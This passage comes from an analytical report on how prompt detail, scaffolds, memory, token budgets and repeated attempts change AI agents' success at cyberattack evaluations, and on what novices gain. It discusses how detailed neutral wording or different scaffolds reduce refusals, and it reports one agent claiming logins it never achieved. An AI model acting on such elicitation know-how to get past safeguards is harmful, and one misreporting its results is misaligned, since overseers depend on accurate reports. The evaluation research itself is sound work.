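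A threshold that mentions only novices leaves open how many of them a model must enable. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's biological and chemical threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 10,000 untrained people wanted to cause such harm, that could mean enabling one of them or all 10,000.

Recruiting a typical group would also be hard. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls a truly representative sample for such a study "probably impossible" and recommends recording who the participants are and studying how different people interact with the system. Evaluators can do something similar in a prompt-based test by describing several operators, such as a layperson, an office worker who is good with computers and a programmer with no security training, and reporting a score for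 each. The results would still depend on the evaluators' guesses about how these people write. Expert prompts would not remove the problem, because experts also vary a great deal, as the contests between elicitation teams showed.

### Weak model or bad wording?

A low score with novice instructions may mean only that the prompt was bad, for example because it led the model to refuse. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found that the models they tested complied with 8% to 34% of the blunt requests in an older benchmark, but with at least 90% of the pair's own requests, which were detailed and neutral. An evaluator who counted those refusals as failures would badly underestimate the models' knowledge. Switching off the safeguards, as UK AISI does, largely removes this problem.

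Wording can also change how well an agent performs when it does comply. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise by several governments in which testers varied the agent's prompt, among other settings, for instance by adding an instruction to reason step by step.

Evaluators can deal with much of this by writing many prompts that contain the same information in different words. Suppose an agent succeeds with two of ten equally plausible wordings and always fails with the other eight. An evaluator who picks one at random has an 80% chance of reporting that the agent can't do the task. An evaluator who tests all ten will find the real success rate of 20%, and can calculate that a novice who tried five of the wordings would have about a 78% chance of finding one that worked.

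The agent might still do far better with a prompt unlike any of the ten. For a developer who wants to know what experts could do with the model, the low score would then be seriously wrong, and only stronger elicitation could correct it. As an estimate of what beginners could do, the score is right as long as hardly any of them would think of the better prompt and nobody has published it.

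## How much worse do agents do with less guidance?

The elicitation gap is how much worse agents do with a vague request than with an expert's instructions. If the gap is small, evaluators can use either and reach the same verdict, but if it is large, one score can't represent what both an expert and a beginner could achieve.

Several research teams have tested the same agents on the same tasks while varying how much information the prompt contained. Removing information cut the number of successes by anywhere from almost nothing to about three-quarters, depending mainly on what kind of information the researchers removed.

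### Knowing where to look

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues compared six models at three levels of information, running each in a programming agent such as Codex or Claude Code. Their web tasks contain 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real applications. At the lowest level, the agent gets only the site's address. The middle level adds the pages where the vulnerabilities are, and the highest also adds the type of each vulnerability.

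The post-exploitation tasks mostly concern what an attacker does after a first break-in. The agent starts from an entry point to one of eight company-like networks and tries to take over as many machines as it can. Added guidance gives the agent first a map of the network and then known weaknesses. Agents had up to 150 steps for a web task and 500 for a network. The scores below are averages over three runs.

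| Model | Web: address only | Web: plus pages | Web: plus type | Network: entry point only | Network: plus map | Network: plus weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 32.1% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 20.6% | 23.9% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
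| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

On the web tasks, nearly all of the benefit came from the list of vulnerable pages. GPT-5.5's score doubled when the prompt included that list and rose by less than one more point when it also named the type of flaw. The average score across the six models was 10.4% with neither hint, 19.3% with the list and 20.4% with both. The agents were poor at exploring. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the start page, but only 11% of those six away.

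An expert who had never seen the site could not have written that list of pages. Finding them is part of the attack, so the rise from 16.1% to 33.0% mostly measures the effect of doing part of the agent's work for it. The rise is weak evidence of how much a skilled operator would improve the agent's results.

The network map helped little. No model gained more than a point from it, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost more than four, although its figures exclude 12 runs in which it refused to continue. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents still had to connect the map to particular machines and plan a route through them. An outside attacker would not have the map, but giving it to these models probably would not have inflated their scores by much on its own. Information about the known weaknesses helped every model.

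Results also varied widely between runs, and agents found many web vulnerabilities in only one of three runs. With the barest prompt, GPT-5.5 solved 28.2% of the web tasks and 43.9% of the network tasks in at least one of its three runs. Those figures are close to its average for a single run with the most detailed prompt, so the measured gap depends partly on how many attempts the operator can make.

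### Knowing what is wrong

ProtoArena, published in October 2026, first removes the guidance on each step, then removes the explanation of the attack and the layout of the system. Miao and colleagues ran five models once on each of 80 tasks at each level of guidance. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how much of its best score each model kept with the least guidance.

| Model | Explanation and steps | Explanation only | Desired effect only | Share kept |
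|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 35.0% | 12.5% | 26% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 25.0% | 8.8% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.0% | 23.8% | 11.3% | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | 32.5% | 23.8% | 11.3% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 26.3% | 21.3% | 8.8% | 33% |

Without the steps for exploiting the weakness, the models kept 67% to 81% of their successes. Also removing the layout and the explanation of the weakness eliminated more than half of the remaining successes. The explanation helped these agents more than the steps did. Even with the full instructions, the best model failed on just over half of the tasks.

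*POMA* (2026) also found that extra guidance made little difference to how well models' exploit programs ran. It gave four models verified information about a vulnerability, then added a reference strategy for exploiting it, and then a skeleton of the code. With the vulnerability information alone, the models scored between 0.755 and 0.780 on how well their programs ran. Adding the strategy, or both the strategy and the skeleton, changed each model's score by no more than 0.03. However, a program can run without achieving anything, so the strategy could have made the attacks more effective without raising the score.

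### Do stronger models depend less on guidance?

In ProtoArena, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored highest with full guidance but kept the smallest shares of their scores without it. Agents that can plan for themselves should lose less when an operator stops planning for them, so the strongest models should have kept the largest shares.

These shares are based on very few successes, though. With the barest prompt, each model solved between 7 and 10 of the 80 tasks. One more success would have raised Kimi K3's share from 23% to 27%. A score of 7 out of 80 (8.8%) has a 95% interval of about 4% to 17%, and a score of 10 (12.5%) has one of about 7% to 21%. Some of the detailed results also look like noise. For example, GLM-5.3 solved six of the 16 tasks about overloading a service with traffic when it was given the steps, and eight when it wasn't.

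AgentCyberRange also doesn't clearly show whether weaker models rely more on guidance. With the barest prompt, GPT-5.5 kept 49% of its fullest-prompt performance on the web tasks and 68% on the network tasks. The corresponding figures were 61% and 50% for Claude Opus 4.7, 62% and 73% for Qwen-3.7-Max, 55% and 78% for GLM-5.1, 40% and 75% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 30% and 44% for Kimi-2.6. Kimi-2.6, the weakest model, kept the least on both sets of tasks, as one would expect if weaker models rely more on guidance. But GPT-5.5, the strongest, ranked only fourth of the six on both.

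The comparison between models changes if the gap is measured in percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell 36 points between ProtoArena's most and least detailed prompts, and Qwen3.8-Max's fell 17.5. By that measure the stronger model depends more on guidance, but mainly because it started from a higher score. Evaluators who track the gap over time should therefore report the scores alongside any ratio or difference.

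In ProtoArena, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 18 more tasks than Qwen3.8-Max with full guidance, but only three more with the barest prompt. Its advantage seems to have been in carrying out an attack from a description, and much less in working out what the attack should be. A test with only the barest prompt would have made the two models look almost equally dangerous.

Neither experiment can show whether the gap shrinks as models improve, because each compares models of roughly the same generation from different companies. Testing one developer's successive models with the same prompts would be a better test of this.

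### One target or a whole domain

In ProtoArena, the operator has already chosen the target, whereas a criminal who wants to break into "some part of this company" leaves that choice to the agent. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* compares the two situations. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, helped build ten practice websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real break-in. The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025.

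When the researchers pointed the agents at one site at a time, the agents solved nine of the ten challenges, six of them for less than a dollar per success, including the cost of failed runs. When the agents were instead given the whole domain that hosted the sites and asked to find vulnerabilities anywhere, they solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites, tested superficial problems and often failed to pursue a promising lead, whereas a human tester narrowed the search as it turned up interesting signs.

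The higher cost would hardly matter to a criminal, because a success still cost between $1 and $10. The unsolved challenges matter more, since a beginner may have no other way to break in. Wiz Research and Irregular do not say how many challenges the agents failed to solve, but they expect newer agents to do better.

Naming a single site also gives the agent both a fact and a judgement about how to work. The agent learns that this site has a flaw, which an outsider would not know. It also stays on one site long enough to find something, which any experienced operator could arrange by saying "choose one and stay with it". The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the fact and the judgement.

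### When a lead does harm

More information can also make an agent do worse. Wiz Research and Irregular used an agent to investigate a real incident in which monitoring software had flagged strange activity on a customer's server. The server showed visitors only a blank error page. The investigators gave the agent three directories found by an initial scan and asked it to work out how the attacker got in.

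The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour and found nothing. It concentrated on the three directories and tried one sophisticated attack after another. A human investigator then took about five minutes to check a much longer list of possible locations, find an exposed management page, and log in with its default password.

The researchers concluded that an agent that starts with partial results sometimes confines its search to them. The case is some evidence for this, but they did not report a run without the three leads, so the agent might have failed without them too. The investigator had also watched the agent fail and used a list almost six times as long as the one used for the first scan.

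False leads hurt some models more than others. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) planted misleading hints and decoy pages in web challenges that agents could otherwise solve. GPT-OSS 120B solved 65% of the challenges when it ignored the decoys and 28% when it visited one. DeepSeek-V4 Flash did about equally well either way, apparently because it soon gave up on a decoy. Agents may visit decoys more often in runs that are already going badly, so the decoys may not have caused the whole difference for GPT-OSS 120B.

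These leads came from the websites, but an operator's wrong guess could have a similar effect. An expert who tells an agent to look for the flaw in the wrong place may get a worse result than a beginner who offers no guess, so evaluators can't assume that the prompt with the most guidance will produce the highest score.

### Advice without answers

Most of the experiments so far changed what the agent knew about its target. They show the value of hints about the answer more than the value of general skill, which an expert could bring to any system. The closest test of general skill is a smaller comparison in the September 2026 study with the decoys.

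Golinelli and colleagues wrote 11 new web challenges and two prompts. The minimal prompt contained a description of the challenge, its address, the format of the flag, and an instruction to explore, form and test hypotheses, and return the flag. The methodical prompt added a structured way of working and a list of common kinds of vulnerability, with typical ways to check for each, but no hints about any particular challenge. In the runs without decoys, five models attempted each challenge five times with each prompt, for 275 attempts per prompt.

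With the minimal prompt, the five models succeeded in 104 of 275 attempts, or 38%. The methodical prompt improved solve rates "only marginally", and the paper doesn't give detailed figures. The low starting score left room for improvement, but many of the failures came from four challenges that hardly any model solved even once. Some of these needed precise timing or a long chain of steps with little feedback, and a list of common flaws may not have been enough to solve them.

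*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) reports a similar result from a stronger starting point. The researchers ran GPT-5 in Codex on 104 web challenges. With Codex's default prompt, which its makers wrote for programming, the agent solved 70 challenges in each of two complete passes. Two prompts with specialist security advice did not improve on that score. Anyone who installs Codex gets the default prompt, so a beginner would have done just as well on these tasks without knowing what advice to add.

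The reanalysis of written guidance by Chacko and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is more compatible with a benefit. The 95% interval around their 8.9-point gain runs from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6. In one challenge, the agent failed all three attempts without a manual, succeeded in two of three with a focused manual, and succeeded in only one of three with the fullest manual. The extra material had apparently steered it towards an unsuitable method. With three attempts in each condition, this only illustrates how advice can backfire.

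Chacko and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because practice systems return quick, unambiguous feedback, which lets an agent correct itself without a manual. They contrast this with SkillsBench, a set of 84 tasks from 11 fields, in which written guidance raised success by 16.2 points on average. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare, where they think feedback is weaker, and only 4.5 in software engineering. They have not tested this explanation directly, and the agent's high score without a manual could also explain the small gain.

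Capture-the-flag tasks may understate the value of an expert operator. An attacker on a live system may get no clear sign of whether an approach is working, so experience could be more useful there. If so, the small gaps found in these experiments would apply mainly to practice tasks.

Models may also already know most of what a general manual contains. Wiz Research and Irregular found that their agents were thoroughly familiar with known methods of attack. But in one challenge, where the way in was an open folder with a common name, the agents wrote their own short lists of names to try instead of using the standard tools for finding such folders. They failed whenever the list lacked the right name. Instructions to use particular tools might have helped more than a survey of common flaws, but the researchers did not test this.

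The main evidence for a large effect comes from *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built five web applications with 118 known vulnerabilities. General-purpose models with a plain prompt found 4% to 8% of them, and 10% to 19% when also given professional testing tools. Specialised agents that follow a penetration tester's procedures found more than half of the vulnerabilities within individual types. The researchers conclude that method matters more than model size.

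The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. One figure is a detection rate within individual types of vulnerability and the other is a share of all 118, so they can't be compared directly. The specialised system also has a separate agent for each type, keeps track of several logged-in users and checks its findings. Much of its expertise is therefore in software that a prompt could not easily reproduce. Dahiya and colleagues also develop the specialised agents and models that they recommend.

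On balance, general written advice seems to add little for current models on short web challenges. None of these four studies tested a long attack across a network, so we don't yet know whether advice would help more there.

### Agents that get only an address

A high score with a bare prompt does not necessarily show that agents no longer need guidance. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 300 practice servers. Each server ran one service with a published vulnerability and either one or three services without known flaws. The only fact the agents received about each server was its address. They had 40 steps or 40 minutes to gain control, and a server counted as broken into if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

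Success rates ranged from 10.7% for the weakest model to 69.3% for the strongest. Models with better scores on a general benchmark tended to break into more servers, with a correlation of 0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the others. But Luo and colleagues used only one prompt, so their results can't show how much better the agents would have done with more guidance.

Comparing success rates across benchmarks is also a poor way to measure the effect of guidance. With similarly bare prompts, Gemini 3 Pro, a model from 2025, broke into 69% of the simpler servers, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 completed 12.5% of ProtoArena's tasks. Most of this difference probably comes from the tasks. The 300 servers have published flaws, and the agents had Metasploit, a public collection of ready-made attacks. Gemini 3 Pro exploited a flaw published after its training data ended, because Metasploit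 contained an attack for it. In ProtoArena, the agent had to build the attack itself and had only one attempt.

The failures suggest where an expert might have helped. Luo and colleagues attribute 42% of them to poor use of the tools. In some runs, a quick scan missed the vulnerable service and the agent attacked a secure one instead. In others, the agent searched the collection of attacks with terms too specific to find the right entry. An experienced operator would probably notice such mistakes, which a beginner might miss. In many of the remaining failures, the tools lacked what the attack required, which advice alone could not have fixed.

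### The missing novice

No novice wrote any of the prompts in these experiments. Liu and colleagues' barest post-exploitation prompt contains the toolkit described earlier and a five-stage work plan, from examining the entry points to moving deeper into the network and repeating the process. It also urges the agent to keep going after each success. Their web prompt specifies what counts as proof for each kind of vulnerability.

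ProtoArena's least detailed prompt doesn't name the attack, but it defines the result in numbers. In one task, the agent must produce a set number of traffic bursts of a set strength within a minute. A person without training would not know that such an effect was possible. Luo and colleagues gave their agents the role of an experienced penetration tester and asked for a particular kind of remote connection. Wiz Research and Irregular still hid flags to mark success when they widened the search to a whole domain, because without a clear marker the agents exaggerated minor findings and struggled to recognise important ones.

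Most of these experiments therefore do not test the difference between a layperson's single sentence and a professional's general brief. The RAND test of Claude Code has the opposite limitation, since it used no expert prompt.

The amount of information in a prompt also doesn't depend on the writer's skill. On ProtoArena, a beginner who pastes in a published vulnerability report might get closer to Claude Opus 4.8's 48.8% than to its 12.5%, while an expert without a report would start from the barest description. An evaluator who treats the lowest information level as "the novice" and the highest as "the expert" would mislabel both people.

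A researcher can make the gap almost any size by choosing what to reveal. In *Memphis* (2026), a simulated task from outside security, an agent arranges for lamps to be made. Average output rose from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps when the agent received a hint covering much of what it would otherwise have had to find out, such as where to buy parts and who could wire them. An operator as skilled as the researcher but without those facts could not have given that hint.

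The measured gaps are therefore unreliable estimates of the difference between a novice and an expert. Answer hints make the gaps too large, because even an expert would often lack those facts. But even the prompts with the least guidance include professional wording, tools and precise goals that a novice would not supply, which makes the gaps too small. Nobody has measured either effect, so a ratio such as ProtoArena's 26% can't serve as an upper or a lower bound on how much of an expert's result a novice would get.

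## How much do scaffolds, tools and repeated attempts add?

Experts improve an agent's results with scaffolds, tools and extra computation as well as with instructions. Novices can install some of what experts build, so the elicitation gap depends partly on how many of the scaffolds and tools are available ready-made.

In March 2024, METR published an early attempt to measure how much scaffolds and tools add to an agent's performance. It tested GPT-4 agents on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a server or answering questions with the help of the web. With METR's simplest scaffold, which offered only a command line and a Python interpreter, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR estimated that OpenAI's post-training, the further training that teaches a raw model to follow instructions, added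 26 percentage points.

METR then improved the prompts and tools and added a second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step. The score rose another 8 points to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Everyone who used GPT-4 got the benefit of OpenAI's post-training, measured at 26 points, while the last 8 points took an outside team's work. If the same held for cyberattacks, an expert's scaffolds and tools would have given little advantage over a novice with a simple agent. But only two of the 195 tasks came from cybersecurity, and METR expected that substantial improvement was still possible. The 26 points may also be too high, because METR had spent only a day or two getting the raw model to work as an agent. Two ready-made open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and an agent built with the LangChain library, also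 did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

UK AISI's figure for elicitation, which equates it with five to twenty times more training computation, goes back to a paper from December 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted the benefits of many techniques into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

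compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

A technique's gain is the training computation a model would need to reach the same score without the technique, divided by the computation actually used to train the model. Toolformer, for example, was a small model with extra training in how to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

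Most of the techniques had a gain above 5 and some had a gain above 20, so "five to twenty" is a loose summary of values that were often minimums. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Each gain applies to a particular benchmark, and they did not know how large the total gain from combining several techniques would be.

The figure is an even worse guide to an expert's advantage over a novice. Developers apply some of the techniques, such as training a model to follow instructions, before release, so every user benefits from them. In 2023, users had to apply others themselves, such as running an elaborate scaffold.

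### One model in several scaffolds

The best evidence that a scaffold can matter a great deal comes from Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026). In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, they had ten professionals and several agents look for weaknesses in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They also built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising agent keeps a task list and notes, writes specialised prompts for as many sub-agents as it needs, and passes their findings to a module that tries to reproduce them.

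Each valid finding earned points for severity and technical complexity. Three of the scaffolds ran the same model, GPT-5. The numbers of valid findings below are calculated from the totals and percentages that Lin and colleagues report.

| Scaffold with GPT-5 | Time counted | Valid findings | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 10 hours | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
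| Codex | under 20 minutes | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, the scaffold from Cybench | just under 2 hours | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

GPT-5 outscored five of the ten professionals with the ARTEMIS scaffold, two with Codex and none with CyAgent. A second version of ARTEMIS, using a mixture of other models, scored 95.2 and beat nine professionals. The choice of models therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of scaffold.

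Codex came within three points of ARTEMIS on severity. Most of the gap between them came from complexity, where Lin and colleagues deliberately rewarded difficult exploits over easy ones. A criminal who wants any way in would care more about severity, and on that measure the ready-made agent was nearly as good. ARTEMIS may also owe some of its advantage to working longer. Codex stopped within 20 minutes, and a beginner could have told it to continue, as Kang and colleagues' software did with its fixed request. Lin and colleagues did not try this, and their sample was too small for statistical tests.

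On Cybench, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the tasks with GPT-5 and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference of about one task in 40. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. They had expected little gain on single-machine tasks, because ARTEMIS adds planning and organisation but no knowledge of security. An evaluator who compared scaffolds only on capture-the-flag tasks could conclude that scaffolds hardly matter, which would be wrong for large networks.

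ARTEMIS didn't replace all of an expert's knowledge. Lin and colleagues gave it hints of varying detail about four weaknesses that professionals had found and it had missed. With hints, it found each weakness at least once. They concluded that ARTEMIS could carry out these attacks but often failed to identify where one was possible.

Scaffolds can also change whether a model refuses a task. Claude Code refused the task and found nothing, while the ARTEMIS version that used some of the same models did not refuse. When safeguards are on, a comparison of scaffolds may therefore reflect differences in refusals as well as in ability.

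### When the ready-made agent wins

A general programming agent can outperform systems built for penetration testing. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, a technical report from Northwestern University, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared general programming agents with purpose-built systems on 120 practice targets. They tracked progress through eleven milestones, from listing the services on a network to obtaining passwords or private data. Given one initial prompt, the standard tools in Kali Linux and no hints, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than all the earlier systems at almost every milestone.

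The purpose-built systems had two disadvantages, however. They ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, an older model, and PentestGPT relies on a human partner, whom the experiment's rules barred from giving any guidance. When Wang and colleagues ran Claude Code on o4-mini, it never reached the third milestone, which was to pinpoint a weakness it could exploit. PentestAgent, one of the purpose-built systems, reached the fourth with o4-mini. The specialists' scaffold therefore seems to have been better when both used the same model.

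Sonnet 4.5 needed Claude Code too. In OpenInterpreter, another general scaffold, it also failed to reach the third milestone on any target. An evaluator who tests a model in an unsuitable scaffold could badly underestimate the model's abilities. A beginner is less likely to make that mistake, because Anthropic offers Claude Code with its own models.

Wang and colleagues then built CheckMate, a system that takes long-range planning away from the language model. A conventional planning program works out which actions are possible, the model picks one, and an agent carries it out. Claude Code, the best ready-made agent, had overtaken older expert-built systems, but CheckMate's success rate was more than 20% higher than Claude Code's. On 20 tasks that both could complete, CheckMate cut time and cost by more than half. Part of the improvement probably came from its prepared commands for specialist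 security tools, since Claude Code tended to write its own scripts instead.

Results like CheckMate's matter less when the ready-made agent already succeeds, as Claude Code did in RAND's test. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that the attacks were now accessible to anyone who could install Claude Code. They thought installing it might still daunt some people without technical skills, but noted that a chatbot can help.

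### Memory as a standard feature

A scaffold with better memory raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, from 62.7% to 99.9% at a lower cost, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark's standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other scaffold, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and replaces long histories with summaries, a technique called compaction.

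Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with an adapter (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

The adapter retains the model's reasoning and uses compaction. Neither feature contains advice about the games, and ordinary users already have both in ChatGPT and Codex, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The benchmark's official scaffold had discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Turning on both features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results with GPT-6 Astra confirm that the effect is large.

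In this case, a plain test scaffold gives the agent less than a novice would get from a commercial product. ARC Prize reports the standard scaffold score to compare models on equal terms, and the adapter score to show what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. A test of what novices could do should use the scaffold novices have, which will often be the more capable one.

The effect may be a different size in cyberattacks, because real networks don't have fixed rules like the games do. But a long attack does require an agent to remember what it has learned.

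### Paying for longer runs

UK AISI used compaction in its cyber tests so that agents could work through very large token budgets. Working with Irregular, AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last.

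The institute also estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with an 80% chance of success, measured by the time a human expert would take. In July 2026, AISI reported that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task that AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes in the same set takes 12 hours. Newer models gained more from the higher limit than older ones.

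At recent prices, many amateurs could afford a run with 50 million tokens. None of UK AISI's runs of that size cost more than $60, and an operator doesn't need any security knowledge to pay for a longer run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* suggests that results at high budgets are informative about well-resourced attackers, and results at low budgets about attackers with less money, but these prices weaken that distinction.

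Skill helps in deciding when to stop spending on an attempt. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for any attempt to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra money only prolongs runs that have already gone wrong. Someone who has never seen how the cost per success changes with the budget would have to guess when to stop.

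More computation also helps some kinds of work more than others. In *Beyond Success Rate*, agents with larger budgets on Cybench typically explored for longer and had more chances to recover from mistakes. On a defensive benchmark, agents often used the extra budget to run more searches after they had already missed the crucial information.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An operator can also spend the money on several separate attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so

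chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, UK AISI's second cyber range, in three of ten attempts. If p, the chance of success on each attempt, is 0.3, then five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success and ten give 97%.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate p, the success rate per attempt, precisely. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. If p were 7%, ten more attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one success, whereas at 30% a success would be nearly certain.

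Treating repeated attempts as independent is a strong assumption, because attempts by the same model share its blind spots. If the model overlooks a weakness once, it may overlook it every time. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time against half of all companies and can never break into the others. Its average success rate is 30% on a single attempt, but more attempts can't raise the average above 50%.

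The table compares three cases that all start from 30%. In the last case, the attempts are independent, but the operator cannot tell good results from bad and picks one at random.

| Attempts | Independent, and the operator recognises success | Half of the targets are impossible | Independent, but the operator picks a result at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% | 30% |
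| 5 | 83% | 49% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 30% |

A live target can also change between attempts. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that an attacker can reset, such as a program copied to the attacker's own machine, from those where the effects of earlier attempts persist. For example, a website may lock an account after several failed logins or block the address they came from. They therefore allow only one attempt in the second kind. This is realistic for an attacker set on one company, but a criminal who doesn't mind which company they rob can make a first attempt on another.

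Earlier attempts can also make later ones easier. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use the progress another model had already made on the same system. If an intruder's first run leaves a way in, the second starts from a better position, and the formula underestimates the chance of success.

If the total number of tokens is fixed, more attempts mean shorter ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares one long run with ten shorter runs that use the same total number of tokens, on benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 41.7% with one run to 60.6% with ten. On the programming and mathematics benchmarks, splitting the tokens added 3 to 6 points on average, and on one of them three of the newer models did worse.

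### Knowing which attempt worked

In the last column of the table, ten attempts are no more useful than one, because the operator can't tell which one succeeded. Most novices would fall between the first column and the last.

UK AISI tested how much models gain from being told whether their answers are right. It let six models submit up to 999 answers to each question. In one condition, software reported after each submission whether the answer was correct. In the other, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with correctness feedback and 9.3 without it.

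Even the 9.3 points overstate what an uninformed user would gain, because a question counted as solved if any submitted answer was right. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

Feedback made less difference where the models could check their own work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, repeated submissions added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Many attacks are also relatively easy to check. Wei and colleagues argue that success is usually obvious in cybersecurity, because the attacker either gains access or doesn't. A novice who asked for a customer database could open the file and see whether it contained customer records.

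Agents sometimes report successes that did not happen. ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with default passwords because the server had answered "OK", but the server had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have noticed, but someone who had only the agent's report and didn't know what an "OK" reply meant might well have believed it.

In UK AISI's cyber tests, software told the agents when they had succeeded, so the results at large budgets depend on a reliable check that an attacker may not have. These results may be about right for break-ins with an obvious outcome, but too high for attacks whose success is harder to confirm.

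Software can supply some of the judgement a beginner lacks. In a small pilot, UK AISI had a language model choose among a model's answers, which recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. ARTEMIS's published code includes a module that checks its findings. But in the version that ran on GPT-5, five of the eleven findings that passed this check were invalid, and a beginner would have had to identify them.

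## What happens when people of different skill use the same models?

A beginner who can't pick out ARTEMIS's false findings will get less from it than its test score implies. Several research teams have measured such losses by giving people the same models and tasks that evaluators use. The share of a model's score that people keep when they use it varies widely, so an evaluator can't just test the model alone and scale the result down by a fixed fraction.

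### How much of a model's score do people keep?

One of the largest losses comes from outside misuse, in medicine. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and let some of them consult language models. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) put diagnostic accuracy at about 95% when the models received written cases directly and 34.5% when laypeople described them. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* reports that people with a model chose the right level of care no more often than a control group and were worse at identifying the condition. They left out information the model needed and had trouble using its suggestions.

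Medical training does not guarantee that someone will use a language model well. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians did not do significantly better with a model than with their usual reference sources, although the model did well on its own.

A biology study used tasks closer to misuse. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Some participants could use several leading models from 2025, and the others had only internet search. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

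Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The researchers describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures).

On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to an hour and a half, so the comparison favors the novices.

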